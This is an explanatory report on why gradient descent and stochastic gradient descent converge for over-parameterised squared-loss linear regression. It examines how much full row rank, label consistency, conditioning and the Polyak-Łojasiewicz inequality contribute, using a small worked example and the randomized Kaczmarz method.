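# Global convergence of gradient methods for over-parameterised squared-loss regression, and the rank conditions behind it

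## What is over-parameterised regression, and what does full row rank mean?

Regression is the task of predicting a number, such as the price of a house, from other numbers, such as its floor area and age. The model is a formula with adjustable parameters, and training means choosing those parameters so that the formula's predictions agree with the known answers in a set of examples. Squared-loss regression measures the disagreement by adding up the squared errors on all the examples.

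A model is over-parameterised when it has at least as many adjustable parameters as equations to fit. Such a model can often match every training example exactly, and simple methods that adjust the parameters a little at a time often find a match. A family of theorems gives conditions that guarantee these methods succeed. For linear models, the usual condition is that the feature matrix has full row rank. This condition concerns which answers the model can fit and doesn't depend on the algorithm used.

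### The fitting problem and two ways to solve it

Suppose there are n training examples, each with a feature vector, which is a list of d numbers, and a label, which is the number to predict. Stacking the feature vectors as rows gives the n × d feature matrix X. A linear model has one weight per feature, and it multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the products. The n predictions are therefore Xw, where w is the list of weights. If y is the list of labels, the residual r = Xw − y is the list of prediction errors, and the loss L is half the squared length of r. Some authors also divide by n, which rescales the loss but does not change which weights minimise it.

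We use a small dataset throughout, with two training examples of three features each: (1,0,1) with label 1, and (0,1,1) with label 2. The predictions are w₁ + w₃ and w₂ + w₃. If all the weights are zero, the residual is (−1,−2) and the loss is 2.5. The weights (1,2,0) fit both labels exactly, so the loss is zero.

"Linear" describes how the weights enter, and the features themselves can be anything. Pareschi (2026), in *From Horner's rule to neural networks*, takes the powers 1, x, x² and so on of a single input as features. The fitted curve bends, yet the problem is still one matrix equation, and splines and trigonometric series lead to the same equation. Over-parameterisation, in Pareschi's account, first appears here in elementary linear algebra, as a loss of uniqueness: with more weights than examples there are typically many exact fits, and something has to select one. (Conventions differ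 at the boundary. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) requires strictly more parameters than equations, and counts one equation for each output of each example.)

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss. The gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, equals Xᵀr, where Xᵀ is the transpose of X (its rows written as columns). Each step replaces w with w − ηXᵀr, where the step size η controls how far the weights move. In the example, the gradient at w = 0 is (−1, −2, −3), so one step with η = 0.1 moves the weights to (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and lowers the loss from 2.5 to about 1.3.

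Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needs less computation per step. In the basic form that Sun (2019) describes in *Optimization for deep learning*, the algorithm picks one example at random and uses only the slope of that example's loss. The step is η times that example's error times its feature vector. If the algorithm picks (1,0,1), the weights move from zero to (0.1, 0, 0.1). Because the two examples share their third feature, the prediction for the other example also moves from 0 to 0.1, even though the step doesn't use its label. Mini-batch SGD averages the slopes over a small random group of examples.

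### Rank, rows and columns

The rows of a matrix are linearly independent if no row is a weighted sum of the others. The rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows, which always equals the largest number of linearly independent columns, so the rank of X cannot exceed n or d. X has *full row rank* when its rank is n, which means that no training example's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others. It has *full column rank* when its rank is d.

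Singular values refine this count. If the weights change by v, the predictions change by Xv. Any matrix X has a set of perpendicular directions in weight space that it maps to perpendicular directions in prediction space, or to zero. The factor by which X stretches each direction is a singular value. In the example, X maps (1,1,2) to (3,3), a stretch by √3. It maps (1,−1,0) to (1,−1), which has the same length, so the factor is 1. It maps (1,1,−1) to (0,0), so moving the weights in that direction changes no prediction. X has two nonzero singular values, so its rank is two, which is full row rank for a matrix with two rows.

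Their squares, 3 and 1, are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, the n by n matrix of inner products between feature vectors. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which this matrix scales vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. The condition number of XXᵀ is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest nonzero one, which here is 3.

Full row rank guarantees that an exact fit exists for every possible list of labels. This is because Xw is a weighted sum of the columns of X, and when the rank is n, such sums reach every point in the n-dimensional space of labels. Vandenberghe (2024), in *Matrix inverses*, states the same fact using a right inverse, a matrix R for which XR is the identity. The weights Ry then fit y exactly, whatever y is. The lecture slides list three right inverses of the matrix in the running example. Applied to the labels 1 and 2, they give the weights (1,2,0), (−1,0,2) and (−½,½,1½),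 all of which fit exactly.

If the rank is below n, the guarantee fails, because the columns do not span the label space and some labels cannot be fitted exactly. *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks* (2025) makes this point about linear models before turning to deep ones.

Full column rank makes the weights that minimise the squared error unique. Two different weight vectors make the same predictions only if X maps their difference to zero, which cannot happen when the columns are independent. TU Delft's *Least-squares solutions* states that minimising weights always exist, and that they are unique exactly when the columns are independent. A linear regression problem therefore has a global optimum whatever its rank, and full row rank guarantees that the loss there is zero.

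Both conditions hold together only if the rank equals n and d at once, which makes X square and invertible. When d exceeds n, full column rank is impossible and the best fit is never unique. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Solving Ax = b* sorts the possibilities by rank:

| Rank of X | Number of exact fits |
|---|---|
| equal to both n and d | exactly one, for any labels |
| equal to n, less than d | infinitely many, for any labels |
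| equal to d, less than n | none or one, depending on the labels |
| less than both | none or infinitely many, depending on the labels |

### Why enough parameters is not enough

At most d vectors of length d can be linearly independent, so full row rank requires d ≥ n. But d ≥ n does not guarantee full row rank, even when the data points are distinct. For example, any linear model's prediction for (2,0) is twice its prediction for (1,0), so it cannot fit a label of 1 for (1,0) and 3 for (2,0). *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) considers n distinct data points with d features and says that if d ≥ n then "we can fit any labeling", but it states the assumption that X has rank n only a few lines later. *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization* (2022) is more careful and assumes both that the features outnumber the examples and that the training set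 is linearly independent.

An MIT OpenCourseWare example has three equations in four unknowns, with coefficient rows (1,2,2,2), (2,4,6,8) and (3,6,8,10). No two rows are the same, but the third is the sum of the first two. For any choice of weights, the third prediction is therefore the sum of the first two predictions. The labels 1, 5 and 6 satisfy this relation and have infinitely many exact fits, but if the 6 is changed to a 7, no exact fit exists.

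For some features, distinct inputs are enough to guarantee full row rank. If the input x is a scalar and the features are the powers 1, x, …, xⁿ⁻¹, then n distinct inputs always give an invertible feature matrix. Vandenberghe proves this by noting that a linear combination of the columns that equals zero defines a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 with n distinct roots, and only the zero polynomial has that many. When d ≥ n, n feature vectors drawn independently from a continuous distribution over all d dimensions are also linearly independent with probability one, which is probably why people so often treat d ≥ n as if it guaranteed full row rank.

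Real datasets can lack full row rank, most commonly because they contain duplicate inputs. Adding features does not fix this, because every feature computed from the input takes the same value on both copies. In the running example, case A is the two original examples. Case B adds a copy of (1,0,1) to case A with the same label, 1. Case C adds the copy to case A with label 3 instead. Cases B and C each have three examples and three features, so d is still at least n.

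| Case | Rows of X | Labels | Full row rank | Consistent | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,0,1), (0,1,1) | 1, 2 | yes | yes | 0 |
| B | (1,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) | 1, 2, 1 | no | yes | 0 |
| C | (1,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) | 1, 2, 3 | no | no | 1 |

"Consistent" means that some weight vector fits every training label exactly. Recent work on SGD, such as *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025), often uses the term "realizable" instead. Consistency depends on both X and y, whereas full row rank depends only on X and makes every y consistent. In case B, the extra equation repeats an existing one, so the same weights fit as in case A. In case C, two examples have identical features but labels 1 and 3. The best prediction for both is 2, which leaves errors of 1 and −1 and a loss of 1. In general, two examples with the same features and labels a and b keep the loss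 at or above (a − b)²/4.

In *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) open their analysis with linear regression and assume full row rank, which ensures that an exact fit exists and the minimum loss is zero. In Case B, both are true without this assumption.

Conflicts like case C occur in practice. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) examined a public set of 5,318 eye photographs and found that 942 of them, or 17.7%, belonged to 464 groups of identical images filed under more than one diagnosis. In 167 of these groups, the same image was labelled both "glaucoma" and "healthy". The set had only six surplus copies of the harmless case B kind. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2023) ranked the training images of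 two standard collections by how sharply a network's loss curves around each image. Duplicates with conflicting labels made up 36 of the top 60 in CIFAR100 and 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet. These counts cover only the extreme end of each ranking, and the overall share of conflicts must be far smaller. These are classification datasets, but if one codes the classes as numbers and fits them under squared loss, each exact conflict keeps the loss above zero, as in case C.

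If we replace the added row in case C with a near-copy, (1,0,1.001), and keep the label 3, the rows become independent. X then has full row rank, and (−1999, −1998, 2000) fits the data exactly. The two nearly identical examples differ by only 0.001 in the third feature, so fitting their different labels requires a weight of 2000 on that feature. The condition number, which was 3 in case A, is now about 28 million. Full row rank is a yes-or-no property, and a problem can have it and still be very badly conditioned.

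### Three meanings of "reaches a global optimum"

Theorems about gradient methods promise convergence to a global optimum, and the phrase can stand for three claims of different strength:

- The loss tends to its minimum, whatever that minimum is.
- The loss tends to zero.
- The weights settle on one particular solution.

If the loss tends to zero, then it tends to its minimum, since a sum of squares cannot be negative. The converse holds only for consistent data. In case C the minimum loss is 1, so the loss cannot tend to zero even if an algorithm converges to the minimum.

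The loss can be zero while the weights keep changing. In case A, the exact fits form a line, (1 − t, 2 − t, t) for any number t, and an algorithm contrived to keep moving along this line without settling would have zero loss at every step. Gradient descent does not do this, because its step is zero wherever the residual is zero. If the weights do settle on a minimiser, the loss tends to its minimum, which may be above zero. The weights can settle even when there is more than one solution. In case A they may settle at any point on the line, and the starting point can affect which.

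Optimisation theory often proves something weaker than all of these. Sun points out that a loss that keeps decreasing and cannot go below zero must converge to some value, but that value could be anything. The classical results for gradient descent show that the gradient tends to zero, or that "every limit point is a stationary point", meaning a point where the gradient is zero. The second result allows the weights to have several limit points, or none. In linear regression, the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), so every stationary point is a global minimum, as Grosse notes in *A Toy Model*. In a neural network, a stationary point need not be a global minimum.

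*On Asymptotic Linear Convergence of Projected Gradient Descent for Constrained Least Squares* (2021) observes that proofs usually track the distance from the weights to the solution when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, and the value of the loss when it is not. For linear regression, strong convexity is equivalent to full column rank, which none of the three cases has. In each case the loss is flat along the direction (1,1,−1) and the minimisers form a line, even in case C, where none of them fits the data exactly.

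## Why does gradient descent reach a global optimum, and how much of that needs full row rank?

With a small enough step size, gradient descent minimises the squared loss of a linear model whatever the rank of the feature matrix, and the excess loss shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. If the matrix has full row rank, the minimum loss is zero for any labels. Both facts follow from a formula for how one step changes the residual.

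### How one step changes the residual

Gradient descent replaces w with w − ηXᵀr. To find the new residual, multiply the new weights by X and subtract the labels:

new r = X(w − ηXᵀr) − y = (Xw − y) − ηXXᵀr = (I − ηXXᵀ)r

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The weights have dropped out, so the next residual depends only on the current one, the step size and the fixed matrix XXᵀ. After t steps, the residual is (I − ηXXᵀ)ᵗ times the initial one. (If the model has k outputs, each output's residual follows this formula separately.)

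XXᵀ is symmetric, so there are n perpendicular directions in prediction space that it only rescales, each by an eigenvalue λ that is either a squared singular value of X or zero. If we split the residual into components along these directions, each gradient step multiplies every component by its own factor 1 − ηλ, independently of the others.

When λ is positive, the component shrinks if 1 − ηλ lies strictly between −1 and 1, which means η < 2/λ. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, gives the tightest limit, so the step size η must be below 2/λmax. If η is at most 1/λmax, no component changes sign. If η is between 1/λmax and 2/λmax, the component with the largest eigenvalue overshoots zero at every step but still shrinks. At exactly 2/λmax, that component changes sign at every step without shrinking, and above 2/λmax it grows, unless the initial residual has no component in that direction. Oymak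 and Soltanolkotabi use the stricter limit 1/λmax in their version of this argument.

When λ is zero, the factor is 1 and the component never changes. If u is a direction with eigenvalue zero, then Xᵀu = 0, so the predictions Xw have no component along u for any w. The residual's component along u therefore comes entirely from the labels, and no choice of weights can alter it. Gradient descent sends the rest of the residual to zero, so the loss converges to half the squared length of the fixed part, which is the minimum loss.

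That is a complete proof that gradient descent reaches the global minimum, and it makes no assumption about rank. The weights settle too. Each step moves them by −ηXᵀr, and Xᵀ maps the fixed part of the residual to zero, so the steps shrink along with the removable error and the total distance travelled is finite. (Where the weights settle depends on where they started, which is the subject of a later section.)

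Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solve the same problem for infinitesimally small steps. The error along each direction then decays exponentially at a rate proportional to that direction's eigenvalue. They also describe a "frozen subspace" of the weights, the directions in which the gradient is always zero. Moving the weights along a frozen direction does not change the training predictions or the training loss, whereas a fixed component of the residual is an error that no weights can remove. An n × d matrix of rank k has d − k frozen weight directions and n − k fixed residual directions. Case A from the previous section has one frozen weight direction and no fixed residual direction, while Cases B and C have one of each.

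### The three cases, step by step

In case A, the feature vectors are (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), and the eigenvalues of XXᵀ are 3 and 1. With η = 1/2, each step multiplies the residual's components along the corresponding eigenvectors by 1 − 3/2 = −1/2 and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the residual's length halves and the loss falls to a quarter. Starting from zero weights, the residual goes from (−1,−2) to (1, ½) and then to (−¼, −½).

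Cases B and C add a second copy of (1,0,1). The eigenvalues become 3 + √3, 3 − √3 and 0, or about 4.73, 1.27 and 0. The step size must now be below 2/4.73, or about 0.42, so the step of 1/2 that worked well in case A makes gradient descent diverge. With η = 1/3, the two nonzero eigenvalues give factors of about −0.577 and 0.577. Each step therefore multiplies the size of the removable error by about 0.577 and its contribution to the loss by 1/3.

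All the runs below start from zero weights.

| Case and step size | Initial loss | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, η = 1/2 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.156 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0 |
| B, η = 1/2 | 3 | 4.5 | 8.25 | 15.4 | 28.7 | none |
| B, η = 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0 |
| C, η = 1/3 | 7 | 3 | 1.667 | 1.222 | 1.074 | 1 |

Cases B and C have the same feature matrix, so their removable errors shrink at the same rate, but their labels differ. The fixed direction is (1,0,−1), which measures the difference between the two copies of the repeated example. In case B, both copies have label 1, and the initial residual (−1,−2,−1) has no component in that direction. In case C, the copies have labels 1 and 3, and the initial residual (−1,−2,−3) is the sum of a removable part (−2,−2,−2) and a fixed part (1,0,−1). The fixed part has loss 1, so the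 run ends at loss 1.

Gradient descent diverges in case B mostly because we wrote L as a sum over examples, so every added example, including a duplicate, tends to make it steeper. If we divide the loss by n instead, a step size of 1 is equivalent to η = 1/2 in case A and η = 1/3 in case B, and it works in both. Step-size limits differ by a factor of n between theorems that sum the loss and theorems that average it, so we need to account for that factor when comparing them.

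### The rate

Let λmin be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XXᵀ and κ = λmax/λmin the condition number. With η = 1/λmax, each step multiplies the slowest component of the removable error by 1 − 1/κ, so the whole removable error shrinks at least that fast. The best constant step size is 2/(λmax + λmin), which makes the factors for λmax and λmin equal in size and opposite in sign. Each step then multiplies every component by a factor of size at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). The step sizes 1/2 in case A and 1/3 in cases B and C are the best by this formula.

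The rate is always linear for a finite, nonzero matrix, because it has finitely many singular values, so the smallest nonzero one is positive. This does not determine how close the rate is to 1.

It is also a worst case over labels. In case A with η = 1/3, the factors are 0 and 2/3. If the labels are 1 and 1, the initial residual lies entirely in the direction with eigenvalue 3, and one step fits the data exactly. If the labels are 1 and −1, the residual lies entirely in the other direction, and its length falls by a third per step.

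### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

The residual formula relies on XXᵀ staying the same throughout training. In a nonlinear model the corresponding matrix changes as the parameters move, so proofs for such models often use an inequality that needs no fixed matrix. Let L* be the minimum loss. A loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality with constant μ > 0 if, at every w,

½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μ(L(w) − L*)

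where ‖∇L(w)‖ is the length of the gradient. The slope can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum, so there are no plateaus or false minima for gradient descent to stop at.

For least squares, the proof takes a few lines. Split the residual into its removable part s and its fixed part. The excess loss L − L* is half the squared length of s, because the two parts are perpendicular. The gradient is Xᵀr, which equals Xᵀs because Xᵀ maps the fixed part to zero. Now ‖Xᵀs‖² = sᵀXXᵀs, and s contains only directions with nonzero eigenvalues, so this is at least λmin‖s‖². Therefore

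½‖∇L‖² = ½‖Xᵀs‖² ≥ λmin · ½‖s‖² = λmin(L − L*)

For X of any rank, the PL constant is λmin, the square of the smallest nonzero singular value of X. No larger constant works, because the PL inequality becomes an equality when s lies along the singular direction for that value.

The loss never curves upwards more sharply than λmax, so a gradient step of size 1/λmax lowers it by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2λmax). By the PL inequality, this decrease is at least (λmin/λmax)(L − L*), so each step multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − 1/κ, which is the linear rate. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) gives this argument for any loss that satisfies the inequality and has bounded curvature.

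For linear regression, the PL bound is looser than the residual formula. Under the formula, each step multiplies the excess loss by at most (1 − 1/κ)², because the loss depends on the square of the residual. In case A with η = 1/3, this factor is 4/9, compared with 2/3 from the PL argument. For badly conditioned problems, the PL argument predicts about twice as many steps as are needed.

The PL inequality can hold for losses that aren't convex. Karimi and colleagues give the example x² + 3sin²(x), which satisfies it with μ = 1/32. The inequality also allows many minimisers, so unlike strong convexity it can hold when d exceeds n. A general theorem for convex losses would guarantee only a slower, sublinear rate of convergence. Gradient descent converges faster on least squares because the loss is strongly convex as a function of the predictions, and the predictions are linear in the weights.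 Karimi and colleagues prove that every loss with this structure satisfies the PL inequality.

Their appendix gives the constant for this class in terms of the smallest nonzero singular value, but that value should be squared. With a single example whose only feature is 0.1, half the squared gradient is 0.01 times the loss, so a constant of 0.1 would be too large. Bassily, Belkin and Ma (2018), in *On exponential convergence of SGD in non-convex over-parametrized learning*, restate the result with the square. They also define the inequality without the factor of ½, so constants from the two papers are not directly comparable. The slip doesn't affect the claim that least squares satisfies the inequality, but anyone who used the printed formula would get wrong rates.

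The inequality dates from 1963, long before its use in machine learning. Polyak's *Gradient methods for minimizing functionals* (1963) used it as a sufficient condition for gradient descent to converge linearly. *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), a retrospective on the 2016 article, notes that it also appeared that year in papers by Łojasiewicz and Leżański. The retrospective also states that the inequality always holds for least squares, which *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) lists as a standard example of a problem that satisfies it.

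### What full row rank adds

Full row rank means that XXᵀ has no zero eigenvalue, so no part of the residual stays fixed and gradient descent drives the loss to zero for every list of labels. Full row rank is also necessary for this, because at lower rank some lists of labels have no exact fit.

The guarantees in this table all assume a step size below 2/λmax.

| Assumption | Guarantee for gradient descent |
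|---|---|
| None on X or y | The loss converges linearly to its minimum, and the weights settle on a minimiser |
| The labels are consistent with X | In addition, the minimum is zero for these labels |
| X has full row rank | In addition, the minimum is zero for all labels |
| X has full column rank | The minimiser is unique, but the minimum may be above zero |

Published proofs can make full row rank look more important than it is. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi bound the length of the new residual by the length of the old one times the norm of I − ηXXᵀ, which is the largest factor by which that matrix stretches any vector. With full row rank and a suitable step size, the norm is below 1 and the residual shrinks geometrically. Without full row rank, the norm is at least 1, so the bound no longer guarantees progress, although the loss can still fall. In case B, the norm is 1 because of the direction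 (1,0,−1), but the residual has no component in that direction, and the loss falls to a third of its previous value at every step. The proof works without full row rank if the same argument is applied to the removable error alone.

Full row rank is still a common assumption. *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi, 2026) studies methods that pass the gradient through a fixed function before each step, such as gradient clipping, which limits the gradient's length. The paper proves that the weights converge exponentially fast to an exact fit, assuming among other things that the smallest singular value of XXᵀ is nonzero, which means that X has full row rank. This assumption ensures that an exact fit exists for any labels, and the size of that singular value enters the convergence bounds. For plain gradient descent on the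 squared loss, the simplest method in this family, consistent labels would be enough to get an exact fit, and the smallest nonzero singular value would appear in the bounds instead.

Full row rank simplifies the PL inequality. It makes L* zero for all labels, so the inequality can use the loss itself instead of the excess loss, and one can check it without knowing the minimum. Bassily and colleagues count this among the practical advantages of the PL condition for models that fit their data exactly, because the loss and the gradient norm are both easy to measure during training.

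### Why full row rank says little about speed

The near-duplicate version of case C from the previous section, with (1,0,1.001) as its third row, shows that full row rank may change little in practice. Its limiting loss is 0 instead of 1, but its smallest eigenvalue is only about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. With η = 1/3, the loss falls quickly to about 1, as in case C, and the two runs are hard to tell apart over the first hundred thousand steps. Halving the loss from about 1 takes roughly six million more steps.

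An extreme case like this needs two almost identical examples, but random data with no near-duplicates can also be poorly conditioned. Suppose the entries of X are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. If n ≤ d, X has full row rank with probability one. When n and d are both large, the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d lie close to the interval from (1 − √(n/d))² to (1 + √(n/d))². Dividing by d doesn't change the condition number, because it rescales every eigenvalue equally.

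| n/d | Eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d | Condition number | Steps to cut the loss a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 9 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 to 2.91 | 34 | about 120 |
| 0.81 | 0.01 to 3.61 | 361 | about 1,250 |
| 0.99 | 0.000025 to 3.98 | about 158,000 | about 547,000 |

The last column assumes the best constant step size and the least favourable labels. The rank condition holds in every row of the table, but the number of steps varies by a factor of more than 10,000. The condition number in this large-matrix limit grows without bound as n/d approaches 1.

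*Distribution of Eigenvalues for Some Sets of Random Matrices* (Marcenko and Pastur, 1967) derives the interval. One of its examples is a sum of projections onto n random directions in N dimensions, which equals XᵀX when the rows of X are random feature vectors of length 1. When n/N tends to a limit c below 1, the nonzero eigenvalues, which XᵀX shares with XXᵀ, fill the interval from (1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)². The remaining eigenvalues are exactly zero and correspond to the frozen weight directions.

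This law describes the proportion of eigenvalues in each range, so it allows a few eigenvalues to fall below the interval, and even one would be enough to ruin the rate. *Limit of the Smallest Eigenvalue of a Large Dimensional Sample Covariance Matrix* (Bai and Yin, 1993) rules this out by proving that the smallest eigenvalue, excluding those that are zero because of the matrix's shape, tends to the lower end of the interval. The entries need not be Gaussian, as long as they are independent and identically distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment.

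*Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) gives bounds on the singular values of finite random matrices. For a Gaussian X, the smallest singular value is on average at least √d − √n and the largest at most √d + √n. If each bound is loosened by 3, both hold for an individual matrix with probability of about 98% or more. With 1,000 features and 250 examples, this keeps the condition number below about 16. With 810 examples, the limit rises to about 150,000, far above the typical value of 361, because √d − √n is just 3.2 and subtracting 3 leaves a lower bound close to zero. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) derives similar bounds for the smallest nonzero eigenvalue when the feature vectors are light-tailed but not necessarily Gaussian.

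When n equals d, the condition number of a finite Gaussian matrix is almost surely finite, but it is typically of order n². Poggio, Kur and Banburski (2019), in *Double descent in the condition number*, point out that conditioning is worst here and improves with either more or fewer features. (They use the ratio of singular values, so their condition numbers are the square roots of the ones in this report.) For random features, then, a model with just enough parameters to fit any labels is also the slowest to train. Adding more parameters does not strengthen the guarantee of zero loss, but it can make gradient descent reach zero loss thousands of times faster.

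Oymak and Soltanolkotabi observe that, for a fixed number of parameters, adding examples can only make the conditioning worse. This is true as long as X keeps full row rank, since an extra row can only lower the smallest of the n eigenvalues and raise the largest. But adding a duplicate example can improve the conditioning if we count only nonzero eigenvalues. The feature vectors (2,0) and (0,1) give eigenvalues of 4 and 1. Adding a copy of (0,1) gives 4, 2 and 0, so the condition number falls from 4 to 2 even though X no longer has full row rank. If the two copies have the same label, gradient descent still reaches zero loss, and does so faster than before if we use the best step size for each dataset.

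## When does stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size converge exactly?

With a small enough fixed step size, SGD converges to the minimum of the squared loss if the data are consistent. If the data are inconsistent, it gets near the minimum and then keeps moving around it. Gradient descent reaches the minimum in all three cases, A, B and C. Whether SGD converges exactly depends on the labels as well as the feature matrix, and full row rank helps only because it makes any set of labels consistent.

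### Why the noise vanishes at an exact fit

An SGD step on example i moves the weights by −ηrᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the example's feature vector and rᵢ is its error. If all n examples are equally likely, the average move is −(η/n)Xᵀr, which points the same way as a gradient descent step. The difference between an individual move and this average is the sampling noise, and it can be large.

At the minimum of the loss, the gradients for the individual examples average to zero, but each may be nonzero. In case C the errors there are 1, 0 and −1, so the three gradients are (1,0,1), (0,0,0) and (−1,0,−1). These sum to zero, so gradient descent does not move. SGD uses one gradient at a time, so two of the three possible picks move the weights away from the minimum, and with a fixed step size these moves never get smaller.

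At an exact fit every error is zero, so an SGD step leaves the weights unchanged whichever example it samples. Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt (2018), in *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models*, define interpolation to mean that each example's loss has zero gradient wherever the whole loss does. For squared loss this is the same as consistency, except in the trivial case where an example's features are all zero. The weights cannot affect the prediction for such an example, so it produces no noise even if its label is wrong.

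The gradient noise also shrinks as the iterates approach an exact fit. Let β be the largest squared length of any feature vector. The squared length of example i's gradient is rᵢ²‖xᵢ‖², so its average over the examples is at most 2βL/n, which goes to zero with the loss L. Vaswani and colleagues call this kind of bound a weak growth condition and show that it holds for any smooth convex losses that share a minimiser.

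A fixed step size therefore works in case B, despite the dependent rows, and fails in case C.

### The randomized Kaczmarz method

In 1937 Kaczmarz published a method for solving linear equations that uses one equation at a time. It moves the current weights to the nearest point that satisfies the chosen equation:

new w = w − (rᵢ/‖xᵢ‖²)xᵢ

This is an SGD step with step size 1/‖xᵢ‖². The first medical scanner used this method, going through the equations in a fixed cycle. Useful estimates of the cyclic version's convergence rate were hard to get because the rate depends on the order of the equations, which a condition number does not capture.

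In 2009 Strohmer and Vershynin, in *A randomized Kaczmarz algorithm with exponential convergence*, avoided the problem by choosing equations at random, with probability proportional to ‖xᵢ‖². Let S be the sum of the squared entries of X, and λmin the square of its smallest nonzero singular value, as before. Each step then multiplies the expected squared distance to the solution by at most

1 − λmin/S

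The proof is short. Let w* be the exact fit nearest to the starting point, and let e = w − w* be the current error in the weights. Because w* fits example i exactly, rᵢ = xᵢ·e. The step removes from e its component along xᵢ, and by Pythagoras the squared length of e falls by (xᵢ·e)²/‖xᵢ‖². The method picks example i with probability ‖xᵢ‖²/S, so the lengths cancel in the average and the expected fall is

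Σ(xᵢ·e)²/S = ‖Xe‖²/S

Each step adds a multiple of a feature vector to e, so e never gains a component in the null space of X. Therefore ‖Xe‖² is at least λmin‖e‖², which gives the convergence rate.

The proof uses consistency to replace rᵢ with xᵢ·e, and it never uses full row rank. Strohmer and Vershynin stated their theorem for consistent systems with full column rank, which excludes all three of our cases. Needell, Srebro and Ward (2013), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz Algorithm*, point out that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue can be used instead when the rank is lower. Bassily and colleagues prove a similar result for mini-batches, using the smallest nonzero singular value.

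In case A, the sum of squared entries S is 4 and λmin is 1, so the factor is 3/4. Both feature vectors have squared length 2, so the method is identical to plain SGD with η = 1/2. In case B, S is 6 and λmin is about 1.27, so the factor is about 0.79, and the duplicate only slows convergence slightly.

The true rate in case A is better than 3/4. From zero weights, the nearest exact fit is (0,1,1), at squared distance 2. If the algorithm picks the second example first, it reaches that fit in one step. If it picks the first example, the squared distance falls to 1.5. After that, picking the same example again changes nothing, while switching to the other cuts the squared distance to a quarter of its value. Each happens half the time, so the expected factor per step is 5/8. The bound of 3/4 is for an error that lies entirely in the slowest direction, but a Kaczmarz step in case A always leaves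 an error that mixes directions.

The bound is exact for some systems. Strohmer and Vershynin build one from perpendicular feature vectors, each repeated several times, and start from an error along just one of them. Each step then either removes the whole error or leaves it unchanged. They also prove that every system they consider has a starting point from which halving the expected squared distance takes at least S/(4λmin) steps.

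Sampling long feature vectors more often can greatly speed up convergence. Needell and colleagues give an example that amounts to one feature vector (√N, 0) and N copies of (0,1). Only the long vector carries information about the first weight, and uniform sampling takes N + 1 picks on average to find it. Under Strohmer and Vershynin's rule, each pick selects it with probability 1/2. The convergence rate depends on the length of the longest feature vector under uniform sampling, and on the average squared length under weighted sampling.

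### Case C and the error floor

The table shows the Kaczmarz method starting from zero weights, with one possible sequence of picks. In case A, the method alternates between the two examples, starting with the first. In case C, it picks examples 1, 2, 3, 1 and 2.

| Case | Initial loss | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1.125 | 0.281 | 0.070 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
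| C | 7 | 3.125 | 1.063 | 2.195 | 2.070 | 1.660 |

In case C the loss comes close to its minimum of 1 and then jumps back up. A step on either conflicting example fits that example exactly, which leaves an error of 2 on the other. That error contributes 2 to the loss, so the loss is at least 2 after any such step.

We can work out the long-run average when all feature vectors have the same squared length β and SGD samples uniformly. Let L* be the minimum loss and e the weight error measured from the best weights. A step on example i changes ‖e‖² by −2ηrᵢ(xᵢ·e) + η²βrᵢ². Adding up over the examples, Σrᵢ(xᵢ·e) equals 2(L − L*), because the fixed part of the residual is perpendicular to Xe, and Σrᵢ² equals 2L. The expected change in ‖e‖² is therefore

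(2η/n)[ηβL − 2(L − L*)]

For η below 2/β the weights neither settle nor run away, so over a long run these changes average to zero. The average loss must then be

L*/(1 − ηβ/2)

In case C this gives exactly 2 for the Kaczmarz step of 1/2, about 1.11 for η = 0.1 and about 1.01 for η = 0.01. If the data are consistent, both L* and the floor are zero.

A lower floor costs time. Going from η = 1/2 to η = 0.01 in case C slows the guaranteed decay of the initial error about 28-fold. Needell and colleagues prove a bound with the same trade-off for strongly convex losses and feature vectors of any lengths. Let μ be the strong convexity constant of the average loss and σ² the average squared length of the example gradients at the minimum. If η is below 1/β, the expected squared distance to the minimiser is at most a term that shrinks geometrically plus a floor of

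ησ²/(μ(1 − ηβ))

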